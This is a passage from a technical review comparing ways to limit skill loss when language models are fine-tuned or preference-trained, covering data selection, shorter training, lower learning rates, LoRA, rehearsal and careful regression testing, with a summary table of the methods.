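| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 | 8.06 | 0.70 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 8.37 |

The selected pairs did less harm than the full dataset and taught the preferences slightly better. But a random 5% of the data achieved between 58% and 97% of the reduction in harm, so most of that reduction came from using less data. Selection matters more for teaching the preferences, where random pairs reduced the gain in all four cases.

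Selection is cheap. The original model has to read every pair once, and after that the developer saves 95% of the training.

Preference accuracy is a weak measure of alignment, however, because the model doesn't write anything. Razin and colleagues saw refusal rates collapse after DPO on pairs whose answers were too similar. Kim and colleagues favor pairs with similar lengths and probabilities, which is a different kind of similarity, but how often their models refuse harmful requests is still worth checking. Kim and colleagues also tuned their method on held-out questions from the same five tests, so its effect on other skills, such as translation, is unknown.

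### Smaller updates and shorter training

Training on the random 5% also tests the effect of simply training less, because three passes take about 50 updates instead of the roughly 1,030 needed for all the helpfulness data.

Shorter training avoided most of Llama's losses and kept most of its gains. On helpfulness, it avoided 61% of the loss and gave up 16% of the gain, and on harmlessness, it avoided 80% and gave up 19%. The results were much worse for Qwen, where shorter training reduced losses and gains by similar proportions. On helpfulness, it avoided 51% of the loss and gave up 42% of the gain, and on harmlessness, it avoided 53% and gave up 57%.

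Early stopping is also difficult because different skills start to decline at different times. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the best point to stop for common sense came after reading and translation had begun to fall, so a developer who watched only the common-sense score would have stopped too late for the other two.

A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues and by Piskorz and colleagues, but it can keep a model from fully learning the new task. It therefore makes sense to try several rates and use the lowest one at which the model still learns the task.

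Results for LoRA are also mixed. It protected reasoning during safety training in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's study, but it did not protect sorting during preference training in Yuan's. It gave a worse trade-off than averaging in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

### Testing for regressions

None of these methods helps a developer who hasn't noticed the regression, and average scores make it easy to miss. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on reasoning alone lost 7.6 points at locating objects, but its mean across all nine tests rose from 46.4 before RL to 52.9. That mean was also higher than the 51.6 of the model trained with equally weighted rehearsal, which kept the skill.

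A small average change can also hide larger changes that cancel out. Qwen trained on the selected harmlessness pairs lost only 0.13 points on average, but its instruction-following score fell by 1.0 point while its HumanEval score rose by 1.2 points, or two more programming problems out of 164. Without HumanEval, the average loss would be 0.47 points.

A developer should therefore report each test separately and include tests of skills that neither the training data nor the rehearsal data covers. The developer should also keep some of these tests out of the tuning process, since a method tuned on five tests will tend to look good on those five.

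Counting individual questions adds information that separate test scores lack, and Harmon and colleagues suggest reporting the count next to the largest loss that was possible. On a test with k options, a model with accuracy A that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer really knows a share of

$$\frac{kA-1}{k-1}$$

Suppose two models guess at random when they don't know an answer, and each forgets the answers to 10% of the questions on a four-option test. If the first model scored 80% before training, it knew about 73% of the answers and has lost about a seventh of them. If the second scored 40%, it knew 20% and has lost half.

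The scorer needs checking as well. In Phan and colleagues' smaller experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 6% on ScienceQA before training and 65% after RL with equal weights. Random guessing would have scored much higher than 6% on these multiple-choice questions, so the model must often have answered in a form that the grader didn't recognize. Vision-R1-7B, another model in their comparison, scored exactly zero on a multiple-choice test about diagrams. Scores this far below chance are very weak evidence of what a model knows, and the same grading failure after training would look like a catastrophic regression.

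A scorer that accepts harmless variations avoids this if the developer sets the rules before seeing the results, as Yuan did. The strict score is still worth reporting separately for developers whose software needs one exact format.

Finally, a test needs enough questions to rule out a loss. Suppose training changes 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, leaving its score unchanged. With N questions, the standard error of the change in score is about √(0.10/N). The 90% interval is then ±3.7 percentage points with 200 questions, which is compatible with a real loss of 3 points, and ±1.2 points with 2,000 questions. If the equivalence margin is 2 points, only the 2,000-question test is large enough to show that the skill was preserved.

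### The methods compared

Thede and colleagues found no remedy that worked in every case, and the other trials suggest the same. The table also includes three remedies from earlier experiments: mixing in pretraining text, using on-policy data, and retraining a model on its own earlier answers.

| Method | Best evidence | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging old and new weights | Better trade-off than most alternatives on a 3B model; small gains on two 7B models (Lin and colleagues) | A search for the ratio; no further training | Unreliable across released models (Harmon and colleagues) |
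| Mixing in pretraining text | Full recovery of InstructGPT's SQuADv2 score | Extra training and access to the old data | Translation recovered only partly; protection faded in a longer run |
| Rehearsing chosen skills | Prevented a 7.6-point loss in locating objects (Phan and colleagues) | Data and training time for each skill | Equal weights slowed new learning; reading text still got worse |
| Selecting preference pairs | Average loss below 1 point in four trials (Kim and colleagues) | One reading of the dataset | No test of written answers or of skills outside the five benchmarks |
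| Training for fewer steps | Avoided 51 to 80% of the loss | Less new learning | Qwen gave up about half of its gain |
| Lower learning rate | Loss of at most 1.3 points, compared with more than 11 at a higher rate | Slower training | Some models never reached the same accuracy on the new task |
| LoRA | Preserved most reasoning during safety training | Very little | Ineffective on an instruction-tuned model; a 30-point loss in sorting |
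| On-policy data | Much smaller losses than SFT on another model's answers | Repeated sampling during training | Larger losses on unfamiliar visual tasks |
| Retraining on the model's own earlier answers | Restored most lost reasoning | Saved answers and a short training run | A 70B Llama model stayed partly impaired |
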